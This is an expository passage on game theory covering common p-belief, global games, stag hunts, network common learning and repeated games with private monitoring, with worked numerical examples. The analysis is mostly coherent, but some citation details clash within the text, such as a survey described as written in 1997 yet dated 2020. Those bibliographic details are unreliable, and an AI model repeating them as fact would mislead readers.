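The same reasoning works for games with more actions and more players. In *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, a survey written in 1997, Kajii and Morris (2020) call a combination of actions *p-dominant* if each player's action is a best reply whenever he assigns probability at least p to the others playing theirs. In the original e-mail game, attacking together is 2/3-dominant against a weak enemy.

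Suppose that F is p-evident and that, throughout F, each player knows that his payoffs are those of some ordinary game without private information. Then, for any p-dominant combination of actions in that game, there is an equilibrium in which everyone plays it whenever F occurs. The proof starts with an equilibrium of a restricted game, in which the players must play their parts inside F but choose freely elsewhere. Inside F, each player assigns a probability of at least p to the others being there too and playing their parts. His own part is then a best reply, so he would choose it even without the restriction.

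In games like the generals', common p-belief also limits when players can cooperate. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) considered two-player, two-action games in which the risky action is a player's best choice if the other player takes it with probability at least p, except in some states where it is never the best choice. Let E be the event that neither player is in such a state. There is an equilibrium in which each player takes the risky action exactly when he p-believes that E is common p-belief. Otherwise, repeated removal of dominated strategies rules out the risky action.

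Monderer and Samet used common p-belief to say when an equilibrium under common knowledge survives a little private information. An equilibrium is *strict* if any player who deviates alone does worse. Every strict equilibrium in a game with finitely many actions is p-dominant for some p below 1, because a small enough doubt about what the others will do cannot outweigh the loss from deviating. Suppose that, with probability close to 1, the payoffs of the game are common p-belief for a p close to 1. Then the game with private information has an equilibrium in which, with probability close to 1, the players act as they do in the strict equilibrium.

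The required p depends on the stakes. To attack together, players need a p of 2/3 if a player who attacks alone loses 2, but 0.99 if he loses 99. If the original equilibrium is not strict, a player may be indifferent between two actions, and the slightest doubt can make him switch to the other. The result then holds only for ε-equilibrium, in which each player, given what he has learned, could gain at most ε by deviating.

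Kajii and Morris also report a converse: if a sequence of games does not approach common knowledge in this sense, then for some payoffs a strict equilibrium does not survive. So common p-belief is the right measure of closeness if we want every strict equilibrium to survive. Later work on distances between information structures builds on this point.

### The wording of the chain

Common knowledge of an event E can be described in two ways. In one, Ann and Bob both know E, both know that both know it, and so on. In the other, Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows E, and so on, with a matching list that starts from Bob. The two descriptions are equivalent for knowledge, and people often switch between them without noticing.

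Morris showed that the two definitions are no longer equivalent when "p-believes" replaces "knows". He calls the alternating version *iterated p-belief*. The definitions differ because a player can p-believe each of two things without p-believing that both are true. For example, someone about to roll a die assigns probability 2/3 to getting at most 4 and 2/3 to getting at least 3, but only 1/3 to both. Common p-belief requires a player to p-believe that several things are true together, while iterated p-belief only requires him to p-believe each one separately.

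His smallest example has six equally likely states. Ann can tell apart the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. Bob can only tell {1, 3, 4} from {2, 5, 6}. The event E is {1, 2, 3}, and p is 0.6.

| Statement | States where it is true |
|---|---|
| Ann 0.6-believes E | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bob 0.6-believes E | 1, 3, 4 |
| Ann 0.6-believes that Bob 0.6-believes E | 3, 4 |
| Bob 0.6-believes that Ann 0.6-believes E | 1, 3, 4 |

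For example, Bob 0.6-believes E in state 4, where E is false, because he cannot tell state 4 from states 1 and 3 and so assigns E a probability of 2/3. Every longer alternating statement is true in states 3 and 4 if it starts with Ann, and in states 1, 3 and 4 if it starts with Bob. State 3 is the only state in which every statement on both lists is true, so E is iterated 0.6-belief only there.

Common 0.6-belief gives a different answer:

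1. Both 0.6-believe E in states 1 and 3.
2. Both 0.6-believe that both do so only in state 3, since in state 1 Ann cannot rule out state 2.
3. Both 0.6-believe the second statement nowhere, since in state 3 Bob assigns it a probability of only 1/3.

In state 3, Bob thinks it 2/3 likely that Ann 0.6-believes E, which she does in states 1 and 3. He also thinks it 2/3 likely that she 0.6-believes that he 0.6-believes E, which she does in states 3 and 4. But both hold only in state 3, so he gives them a joint probability of 1/3, and the chain breaks because this is below 0.6.

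A high iterated belief does not guarantee even a moderate common belief. Morris constructed an event that is iterated 0.999-belief with probability 0.999 but is never common 0.501-belief. His construction uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states, though he proved only that a gap this large needs at least nine. If the number of states is fixed, a sufficiently high iterated belief does guarantee common p-belief.

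Equilibrium behavior depends on common p-belief rather than iterated p-belief. Morris gives a game in which each player gains 9 if both act and loses 10 by acting alone, so a player needs the probability that the other acts to be at least 10/19, just above one half. Even if the payoffs are iterated 0.999-belief almost all the time, it can be that nobody ever acts. Iterated belief matters when players repeatedly revise their plans, each choosing a best reply to the other's previous plan. It then determines when both will keep acting through every revision, though Morris did not find this process especially compelling.

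### A version in which the definitions agree

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure closeness to common knowledge differently. They ask whether an event A is nearly common knowledge on another event B, instead of at a single state. A is *(δ, ε)-common knowledge* on B if two conditions hold:

- For each player there is an event that he can always recognize and that differs from B by a probability of at most δP(B).
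- The probability that B occurs without A is at most εP(B).

If δ and ε are both zero, each player can recognize B exactly and B implies A, so A is common knowledge whenever B occurs.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues proved that this definition agrees with both the chain about what both players know and the alternating chain. They require each event in a chain to lie inside the ones before it, which excludes the situation in the six-state example, where Bob considers two events that overlap only in part. They present the agreement as an advantage over common p-belief, but this is true only for the alternating chain, since Monderer and Samet's theorem already gives the other chain an equivalent definition without a hierarchy.

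The new measure is little help in predicting whether players can coordinate, as the e-mail game shows. Let A and B both be the event "the enemy is weak", and suppose one message in twenty gets lost. Ann always recognizes this event. Bob recognizes the event that he has received a message, which differs from the enemy being weak only when Ann's first message gets lost, one time in twenty. So the enemy's weakness is (0.05, 0)-common knowledge on the event that he is weak. Yet if a general who attacks alone loses 2, the generals never attack.

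The reason is that (δ, ε)-common knowledge is close to what Morris, following Geanakoplos, calls *weak common p-belief*. An event has this property when it would be common p-belief if the players ignored some of their information. Suppose Ann notices only whether the enemy is weak, and Bob notices only whether he has received a message. Then "the enemy is weak" is common 0.95-belief whenever Bob has received one. Ignoring the other information in this way is equivalent to limiting the exchange to one message, which would allow the generals to attack, but they cannot make themselves forget the later messages.

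Weak common p-belief is instead the right notion for studying how far two people can disagree. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people with a common prior have common knowledge of the probabilities they assign to an event, those probabilities must be equal. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, restate the approximate version, which Monderer and Samet proved and Zvika Neeman later sharpened. If the two probabilities are common p-belief, they differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.9, for example, they cannot be 30% and 45%. Pacuit and Yang extend the result to ways of measuring belief other than probability.

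Under (δ, ε)-common knowledge, the corresponding limit on disagreement is (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), provided that 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0, the limit is about 0.095. Pawlowitsch and colleagues' result also covers continuous sets of states. In these sets, the probability that someone holds any exact belief is usually zero, so Pawlowitsch and colleagues let the two people's probabilities lie in known ranges instead of having known values.

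### When a likely event is enough

To use common p-belief, one has to know what the players believe about each other. An outsider may only know how likely the event is overall. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 1997, found that for p below one half, this can be enough. If two players have a common prior, then

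P(C^p(E)) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(E)) × (1−p)/(1−2p).

The bound applies to events that combine something Ann knows about herself with something Bob knows about himself, such as "both are patient". A similar but weaker bound holds for other events.

The factor (1−p)/(1−2p) bounds the probability that E is not common p-belief, as a multiple of the probability that E is false. To derive it, we first remove the states where E is false, then repeatedly remove any states where a player fails to p-believe what remains. A player fails to p-believe it only if he assigns a probability of more than 1−p to the states already removed. The newly removed states therefore have less than p/(1−p) times the probability of the earlier ones he cannot distinguish from them. With p = 0.25, this ratio is 1/3. In the worst case, the first round adds a third of the probability that E is false, the second adds a ninth, and so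 on, for a total of 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 times that probability. If E has a probability of 0.98, the removed states have a probability of at most 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03, so E is common 0.25-belief with a probability of at least 0.97.

| Required p | Largest factor by which doubt can grow | Guaranteed probability of common p-belief if P(E) = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.125 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
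| 0.40 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 or more | no limit | 0 |

This has a direct use in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose patient players have a discount factor of 2/3 and impatient ones always defect. Against a cooperator, grim trigger is worth 9 to a patient player and defecting is worth 6. Against a defector, grim trigger still loses 1. It therefore pays if the other is at least 25% likely to cooperate. If both players are patient with probability 0.98, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate with probability at least 0.97, whatever they have learned about each other. (Here all patient players are equally patient. If they differ, so do the probabilities they require, and f-belief has to replace p-belief.)

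When p is one half, the ratio p/(1−p) reaches 1 and the doubt no longer dies out. Suppose the enemy is weak with probability 0.95 and neither general learns anything more. Both assign 0.95 to a weak enemy, and each knows that the other does. If a general loses 2 by attacking alone or by attacking a strong enemy, the two can attack together for an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 each. Now suppose Ann learns how strong the enemy is and the computers exchange messages, but one message in twenty gets lost. If Bob hears nothing, he thinks the enemy is strong with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.51, so he holds back. The usual argument then applies to every later message, and both generals end up with 0. Morris considers it a striking feature of common p-belief that better information can reduce it.

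Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium *robust* if behaviour close to it remains possible in every game whose payoffs are almost certainly the original ones. If a player who attacks alone loses 2, attacking is worthwhile only when the other player attacks with probability at least 2/3, while holding back requires only a 1/3 probability that the other holds back. Holding back is therefore the robust equilibrium. If the loss is 0.9, attacking together is robust instead. With more players, an equilibrium is robust if the probabilities they each need that the others will play their part add up to less than 1, which for three players with equal requirements means less than 1/3 each. Some equilibria are robust without meeting this condition.

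This bound requires a common prior, although Monderer and Samet's theorem does not. Kajii and Morris give an example, presented here with 200 states in a row. Ann cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, and Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. Beforehand, Ann spreads a probability of 0.99 evenly over the odd-numbered states, and Bob does the same over the even-numbered ones. Both therefore assign 0.99 to the event that the state is 3 or higher. But when either of them cannot tell two states apart, that person is 99% sure that the state is the lower one. In state 3, Bob is nearly sure that the state is 2, where the event is false. In state 4, Ann is nearly sure that the state is 3, where Bob doubts the event. The same reasoning continues up the row, so the event is never common p-belief for any p above 0.01.

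## Global games: how doubt about a few types spreads to all, from 1993

In the e-mail game, all the doubt starts from one case, the strong enemy, against whom attacking is never worthwhile. Many decisions also have an opposite extreme, in which the risky action is worthwhile whatever anyone else does. For example, a project may be so good that a firm would invest in it alone. Doubt can then spread from both extremes, and it may help or harm cooperation.

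Global games have been a field of their own since van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a wide range, and each player sees them with a small error. The players would often have two equilibria to choose from if they saw the payoffs exactly, but even a tiny error may leave only one.

### Two investors

Ann and Bob each decide whether to invest in a project of quality θ:

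| | Bob invests | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Ann stays out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Morris and Shin work through this example in *Global Games* (2000), crediting it to van Damme and Carlsson. Suppose first that θ is common knowledge. If θ is above 1, both players invest, because investing is profitable even for a player who invests alone. If θ is below 0, both stay out. If θ is between 0 and 1, investing together and staying out together are both equilibria.

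Now suppose that Ann and Bob each see a signal equal to θ plus an error of their own. Beforehand, θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, so Ann's best estimate of both θ and Bob's signal is her own signal, x. The difference between their signals is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If Ann thinks Bob will stay out with probability s, investing is worth x − s to her, so she invests when s is less than x.

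1. If Ann's signal is above 1, she invests even if she is sure that Bob won't. The same is true for Bob.
2. Suppose Ann's signal is 0.95. She would lose 0.05 by investing alone, but there is a 31% chance that Bob's signal is above 1, in which case he invests by step 1. Investing is therefore worth at least 0.95 − 0.69 = 0.26. The same argument works for any signal above 0.88.
3. Bob can work this out, so he can count on Ann to invest whenever her signal is above 0.88. This makes it worthwhile for him to invest at any signal above 0.80, and the same goes for her.

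The argument also works upward from low signals. A player with a signal below 0 stays out, so a player with a signal slightly above 0 has reason to stay out too.

| Round | Stay out below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If players invest above k in one round, then in the next they invest above the number b that solves

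b = Φ((k − b)/0.1),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The right-hand side is the probability that Bob's signal is below k when Ann's is b. The process settles only when b equals k, which means that k = Φ(0) = 1/2.

Smaller errors don't change the outcome, just as more reliable messages didn't help the generals. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the second round lowers the upper threshold only to 0.98, and many more rounds must follow, but the threshold still ends at one half.

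If θ is 0.4, both players would gain 0.4 by investing together. But with small errors they almost certainly stay out, even though each is almost certain that θ is far above 0 and that the other thinks so too. If θ is 0.6, they almost certainly invest, and they can no longer end up in the equilibrium where both stay out. With the errors used in the table, each invests with probability 0.08 when θ is 0.4 and 0.92 when θ is 0.6.

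All of this depends on the extreme cases being possible. If everyone knew that θ was between 0 and 1, neither column of the table would have a first step, and "always invest" and "never invest" would both be equilibria.

### Why one half

When Ann's signal is exactly at the threshold, she thinks Bob's is equally likely to be above or below it, so she expects him to invest with probability one half. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the action that does better against an opponent who plays each action with probability one half is called *risk-dominant*, a term from Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-player, two-action games generally, the players have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

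Holding back is the risk-dominant action if a general loses 2 by attacking alone, but attacking is if the loss is only 0.9. Kajii and Morris found the corresponding equilibria to be robust. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, requiring risk dominance raises the patience that grim trigger needs from 1/3 to 1/2.

In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson consider games with more players, using Rousseau's example of a group of hunters. Each can help to hunt a stag or hunt hares alone. A share of the stag is worth 1, and the hunt may need some or all of the hunters. Hunting hares is worth x, which each hunter estimates by looking around. If the errors all come from the same distribution, each hunter thinks her estimate is equally likely to be the lowest in the group, the second lowest and so on. A hunter whose estimate is at the threshold therefore thinks that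 every possible number of others is equally likely to join the stag hunt.

Suppose there are ten hunters and the stag escapes unless all of them take part. A hunter at the threshold thinks there is a one in ten chance that all nine others will join, so she joins only if x is below 0.1. If five hunters are enough, she needs at least four others to join. The number of others who join can be anything from zero to nine, and six of those ten possibilities are four or more, so the threshold rises to 0.6.

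Other theories of how players choose between equilibria agree on a threshold of one half for two hunters, but not for larger groups. If three hunters all have to take part, the global game gives a threshold of 0.33, while Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance gives 0.38. Two alternatives by Werner Güth, one with Bernd Kalkofen, give 0.5 and 0.25. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the global-game result to any number of players and actions, as long as higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to others. As the errors shrink toward zero, a single outcome again remains, but which one may depend on the exact distribution of the errors.

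### Beliefs about rank

Real investors may not receive a number with a normally distributed error. In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) replaced the signals with a condition on players' beliefs. A player's *rank belief* is the probability she assigns to her payoff parameter, here her estimate of θ, being higher than the other player's. In the example above, it is one half at every signal. Morris, Shin and Yildiz proved that each player has only one rationalizable action if it is nearly common knowledge that rank beliefs are one half.

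Let x be the highest estimate of any type, of either player, that might still stay out after every round of removal. Any type with a higher estimate invests. A player with estimate x thinks it 50% likely that the other player's estimate is higher, so investing is worth at least x − 1/2 to her. If x were above 1/2, she would invest, which contradicts the definition of x. So every type with an estimate above 1/2 invests, and a similar argument shows that every type below 1/2 stays out.

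The condition can fail if the players share information. If Ann and Bob both read only the same report, neither is more optimistic, and both equilibria return. It can also fail if they know a lot about θ beforehand. Suppose such projects are usually worth about 0.3 and Ann's signal is 0.7. She will suspect that her error was positive and that Bob's signal is lower, so her rank belief is above one half. As the errors shrink, the signals matter more than this prior knowledge, and rank beliefs return to one half.

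*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* extends this analysis to very large populations. Investing now pays θ − 1 plus the share of the population that invests, and a player's rank is the share of the population she expects to be no more optimistic than she is. Suppose everyone in a group has a rank within 0.05 of one half, expects at least 95% of the population to meet this condition, expects at least 95% to expect that, and so on. Then anyone in the group whose estimate of θ is above 0.6 has to invest, and anyone whose estimate is below 0.4 has to stay out. The proof doesn't require a common prior or any account of where the beliefs came from.

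The proof also uses a chain of beliefs in which the required probability varies. A player with estimate x can reasonably invest only if she expects at least a share 1 − x of the others to invest, so the required share falls as her estimate rises. In Maor and Solan's f-belief, the required probability depends on a player's patience in the same way.

*Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that more closely correlated signals do not always make it easier for players to act together. In its example, two depositors decide whether to leave their money in a bank, with the same payoffs as the two investors. Each sees a low, middle or high signal of the bank's health. Those with a low signal run and those with a high signal stay, so the size of a possible run depends on what those with a middle signal do. A depositor with a middle signal will join a run if the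 other depositor is likely enough to have a low or middle signal.

Now suppose the two depositors less often see one low and one high signal, and more often see one middle and one high signal. The correlation between their signals rises, but a depositor with a middle signal now thinks it more likely that the other has a high signal and will stay. She may therefore stay too, and the large run is no longer an equilibrium. Basak and colleagues therefore propose comparing the probability that a player with each signal assigns to others having seen the same one. They proved that, in a broad class of games with two actions, raising these probabilities without raising the probability a player assigns to any different signal never removes an equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy.

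Studying bank runs is one of the main uses of global games. In *Multiple equilibria?*, Anand and König (2026) recommend that policymakers use these models to judge when measures such as liquidity support or disclosure rules would make the financial system more stable.

### Private temptations

The hunters all estimate the same thing, so a hunter who sees many hares expects the others to have seen many too. What if their temptations are unrelated? van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each come across a hare with a small probability ε, independently of one another. A hunter who sees no hare can still go home and save herself an effort worth c. If the hunt needs all n hunters, there is an equilibrium in which everyone without a hare takes part, as long as

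(1 − ε)^(n−1) ≥ c.

For ten hunters and ε = 0.01, the left-hand side is about 0.91, so they can cooperate even if staying home is worth 0.9 to each of them, whereas in the global game they gave up at 0.1. A hunter who sees no hare has no reason to think the others saw one, so the doubt about each of them stays at 1%. Van Damme and Carlsson concluded that the right model depends on the situation.

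Unrelated temptations can still destroy cooperation if they vary continuously. Jelnov, Tauman and Zhao (2020), in *Stag Hunt with unknown outside options*, study two players who get 1 each if both cooperate. Someone who cooperates alone gets 0. Defecting is worth d, which each player knows only for himself. (They also allow a bonus for defecting against a cooperator, which is left out here.)

Suppose each player's d is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.05. About 5% of types have a d above 1 and always defect. The other player therefore cooperates with probability at most 1/1.05, or 0.952, so types with a d above 0.952 defect as well. This lowers the probability of cooperation to at most 0.952/1.05 = 0.907, so types above 0.907 also defect. Each step of this reasoning divides the threshold by 1.05. After 15 steps it is below one half, and in the limit it is zero. If the game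 is played once, everybody defects, although 95% of types would prefer that both cooperate.

In general, if F(d) is the probability that the other player's temptation is at most d, an equilibrium threshold must satisfy d = F(d). With the uniform distribution this becomes d = d/1.05, whose only solution is zero. The hunters who came across hares could still cooperate because nearly all of them had the same temptation, so there were no types just below the defectors who would begin to doubt as well. Two players can also cooperate if, for instance, 90% of types have a d below 0.5. Those types will all cooperate if they can count on one another, since 0.9 is more than any of them gets by defecting.

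The outcome changes if the players may meet a second time. There is then an equilibrium in which types below some threshold cooperate in the first round, and what happens next depends on who cooperated:

- If both cooperated, they do so again.
- If only one did, both cooperate in the second round unless the defector's d is above 1.
- If neither did, both defect again.

A player who cooperates alone in the first round gets nothing for it in that round. But the other player learns that he is willing to cooperate, and most players who defect in the first round do so only out of caution. His cooperation therefore has a good chance of leading to mutual cooperation in the second round.

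If a second round happens with probability only 0.1 and d is between 0 and 1.05, the threshold is about 0.48. For a type at the threshold, cooperating in the first round brings 0.46 on average and defecting brings 0.48. The second round makes up the difference, because the other player defects at first with probability 0.54, and 91% of the types who do so will cooperate with someone who has cooperated. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.54 × (0.91 − 0.48), or about 0.02, which is enough to stop the doubt from spreading further.

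The threshold rises if fewer types are sure to defect. It is 0.90 when d is between 0 and 1.001, even if the chance of a second round is still only 0.1. Jelnov and colleagues proved that for distributions close enough to the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in both rounds with probability close to 1, however small the chance of a second round. Defecting in both rounds is also an equilibrium, so a possible second round does not guarantee cooperation.

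### Lines and grids

In a global game, doubt persists because each player's signal has its own error. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) shows that whether players can end this doubt by sharing their signals depends on the shape of the network.

Each agent in an infinite network chooses between a safe action, which pays 0, and a risky one. The risky action pays off only if conditions are good and all of the agent's neighbours take it too, and otherwise brings a loss. Let q be the lowest probability of success at which the risk is worthwhile. Good and bad conditions are equally likely beforehand, and each agent receives a signal that is correct with probability p, say 0.7. Each agent then sees the signals of everyone within r steps of her. If r is large, she is almost certain whether conditions are good.

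Take a line of agents with r = 1, so that each sees her own signal and those of her two neighbours, and let q be 0.75. Ann, Bob, Carl and Dee stand next to one another in that order. Suppose the signals around them are as follows:

| Agent | Left neighbour's signal | Own signal | Right neighbour's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | good | good | good |
| Bob | good | good | bad |
| Carl | good | bad | bad |
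| Dee | bad | bad | bad |

Dee sees only bad signals, so she plays safe. Carl sees all of Dee's signals except the one on her right. Even if conditions are good, that signal is bad with probability 0.3, in which case Dee plays safe, so Carl's chance of success is at most 0.7. He needs 0.75, so he plays safe too. Bob sees all of Carl's signals except the last. If that one is bad, Carl has the signals in the table and plays safe, so Bob's chance is also at most 0.7 and he plays safe. Ann sees three good signals, but for the same reason she can't be more than 70% sure that Bob won't play safe, so she also plays safe.

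A larger r makes the row longer but leaves each step the same. If Ann sees 20,201 good signals, she still misses only one of Bob's signals. If it is bad, he may have to worry about Carl, and so on to someone far away who sees only bad signals. So whenever q is greater than p, all agents on the line play safe in every equilibrium, however many signals they share. This is the same argument as in the e-mail game, with distance along the line in place of the number of messages.

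On a two-dimensional grid, an agent with r = 100 also sees 20,201 signals, but her neighbour sees 201 that she doesn't. Their information overlaps less than on the line, yet she can predict his decision better. Even in good conditions, a single unseen signal is bad with probability 0.3. But of 201 unseen signals, about 70% will be good, and there is only about a one in a thousand chance that fewer than 60% are good.

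Suppose everyone takes the risk if at least 60% of the signals they see are good. Even if Ann only just reaches 60%, the signals that only Bob sees will probably raise his share. But Bob doesn't see 201 of Ann's signals, and those may be the good ones. To be sure that he will take the risk, she has to check the area they both see as well as her own. Bob has to do the same with his other neighbours, so Ann also has to check the areas that she and Bob share with them, and so on.

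The equilibrium in the proof therefore requires enough good signals in every sizeable area visible to every member of some group of agents. On the grid, these areas are tilted rectangles. Their number grows only as a power of r, while the chance that any one of them causes a problem shrinks exponentially. For any q below 1, a large enough r makes it almost certain that an agent takes the risk when conditions are good and plays safe when they are bad.

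The counterpart of common p-belief here is *network q-belief*. An agent has it if she believes with probability at least q that conditions are good and that all her neighbours have it too. On the grid, it eventually holds almost always when conditions are good, but on the line it never holds if q is greater than p.

Other networks can fail in the same way as the line. Suppose a network contains a path along which each agent sees at most m signals that the one before her does not, and which is so long that its two ends see no signals in common. Then everyone in the network plays safe if

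q > 1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.91 for m = 2 and 0.973 for m = 3, so a wider path causes failure only when the risky action requires more confidence. The known conditions for success and failure do not cover every network between the line and the grid, but a grid with one long enough corridor attached fails if q is greater than p. The agents in the corridor never take the risk, so their neighbours can't either, and the failure spreads across the whole grid.

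## Repeated games in which each player sees different signals of past play, 2002 to 2012

In the games so far, the hidden facts concerned payoffs or outside conditions, but when players meet repeatedly, their past moves can be hidden too. Suppose Ann and Bob know how patient the other is but can't see each other's moves. Each gets a signal of the other's last move that is usually right, and neither sees the other's signal. Game theorists call this *private monitoring*. The standard example, from the economist George Stigler in 1964, is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a month of low sales may mean that a rival secretly cut its price or just that fewer customers came.

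If Ann and Bob follow grim trigger, Ann needs to know whether Bob has seen a defection. His signal may have shown one even though she cooperated. He may also think that she has seen one, or that she thinks he has, and each round adds another pair of signals for them to form beliefs about. If the signals were public, both would always know whether the punishment had begun.

### Two rounds of trade

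Bad signals are hard to act on even when the game lasts only two rounds. In an example from Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, two traders exchange fruit. Each can send good fruit, send poor fruit or stay out of the trade. With illustrative numbers, Ann's average payoffs in each round are:

| | Bob sends good fruit | Bob sends poor fruit | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
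| **Ann sends good fruit** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ann sends poor fruit** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Ann stays out** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Good fruit spoils on the way 5% of the time, independently for each shipment. In the second and last round, nobody sends good fruit, but trading poor fruit and staying out are both equilibria. The traders can therefore use that round to reward or punish what happened in the first.

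If both players could see both deliveries, they could send good fruit in round one and trade again only if both shipments arrived in good condition. Sending poor fruit would gain Ann 1 at first, but she would give up a 90% chance of getting 3 instead of 1 in round two, a loss of about 1.8.

Now suppose each player sees only the fruit they receive. Ann sends good fruit and gets poor fruit back. She is supposed to punish Bob by staying out. But if Bob is following the plan, he sent good fruit and it spoiled. Her own shipment probably arrived safely, so there is a 95% chance he will trade. Trading is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 to her and staying out is worth 1, so she trades. Bob can work this out, so he sends poor fruit in round one, and so does she.

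Letting Ann and Bob talk by telephone would not help. Ann has no reason to think Bob cheated, and if a complaint led both to stay out, she would lose by complaining.

Ann will punish only if Bob might really have cheated, so some cheating has to be part of the plan. In one equilibrium with these payoffs, each trader sends good fruit with probability 0.57. A trader who sent and received good fruit trades again, and any other trader stays out. As spoilage becomes rarer, the probability of sending good fruit falls towards one half. Bhaskar and van Damme proved that the traders cannot get close to full cooperation in this way, however rare the errors. They can get close if a public lottery is used to decide when both should ignore the first round and trade anyway.

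### Grim trigger with false alarms

Grim trigger has the same flaw. Suppose Ann and Bob play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both are sure to start with grim trigger, and each signal is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. After round one, Ann knows that Bob cooperated, whatever her signal shows. His next move depends on what he saw, and there is a 95% chance that he saw her cooperate. So she is 95% sure that he will cooperate next, even if her own signal was bad.

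Grim trigger requires her to cooperate in one case and defect in the other. Both could be optimal only if she were exactly indifferent between them at 95% confidence. Even then, the plan would fail a round later, because a second good signal would leave her 94.7% confident and she would defect. *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000) reports a broader result by Hitoshi Matsushima that if signals are independent and nobody randomizes, players generally have to play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means always defecting.

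Sekiguchi found a remedy in 1997, and *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) extended it. Before the first round, each player privately chooses at random between grim trigger and always defecting. A bad signal can then mean that the other player has been defecting from the start.

For example, suppose signals are wrong 1% of the time and both players have a discount factor of 0.4. Each player starts with a 77.5% chance of playing grim trigger, which makes the other indifferent between the two strategies. If Ann cooperates and her first signal is good, her confidence that Bob will cooperate next rises to 99%. If it is bad, her confidence falls to 3% and she defects. If her first bad signal comes after many good ones, her confidence falls from 99% to 49%, because Bob may have wrongly received a bad signal in the round before.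 This is still below 77.5%, so she is willing to punish him.

This does not work with more patient players, because they are too forgiving. With a discount factor of 0.9, Ann would cooperate even if her confidence were only 7%, so a single bad signal would not make her defect. Bhaskar and Obara solve this with a public lottery that sometimes tells both players to start afresh. If the current game continues with probability 4/9 after each round, the players weigh its future as if their discount factor were 0.4. With a suitable lottery, payoffs come close to those of full cooperation as errors become rare. Plain grim trigger can also work if errors tend to occur together, because a false alarm for Ann then makes one for Bob more likely.

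### Making the beliefs irrelevant

All these calculations track how Ann's confidence changes with each signal. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, she can ignore that confidence because her strategy is a best reply whatever Bob has seen. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, constructs one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player cooperates after a good signal and defects with some probability q after a bad one, regardless of earlier signals.

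With the payoffs used throughout, cooperating costs Ann 1 in the current round whatever Bob does, and a defection by Bob costs her 3 whatever she does. If signals are right with probability p, cooperating lowers the chance that Bob gets a bad signal by 2p − 1. It therefore lowers the chance that he defects in the next round by (2p − 1)q. Ann is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if

1 = 3λ(2p − 1)q.

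With λ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, q is about 0.41. Bob's earlier signals affect what he does now, but they change Ann's payoff by the same amount whether she cooperates or defects. She is therefore indifferent between the two after every history, so she is willing to punish with the probability that keeps Bob indifferent too.

Little cooperation is lost. Always cooperating is one of Ann's best replies, and it earns her 3 in every round except the 2% in which Bob acts on a false alarm, so she averages 2.94 per round. Since q cannot exceed 1, the method works only if λ(2p − 1) is at least 1/3. With perfect signals, this is the same patience that grim trigger needs.

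*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) proved that if players are patient and signals are accurate enough, strategies robust to private monitoring can support any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than he could secure alone. In Olszewski's version, one player can defect without punishment in almost half of the rounds while the other still has a reason to cooperate. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2005) found that the Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually favourable. In most other games, belief-free strategies cannot support all of these payoffs, even when signals are almost free of error.

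The method also relies on players being indifferent between their actions. Ann gains nothing by punishing with probability 0.41 instead of never punishing. Heller (2017) showed in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, because small changes in opponents' behavior can disrupt them.

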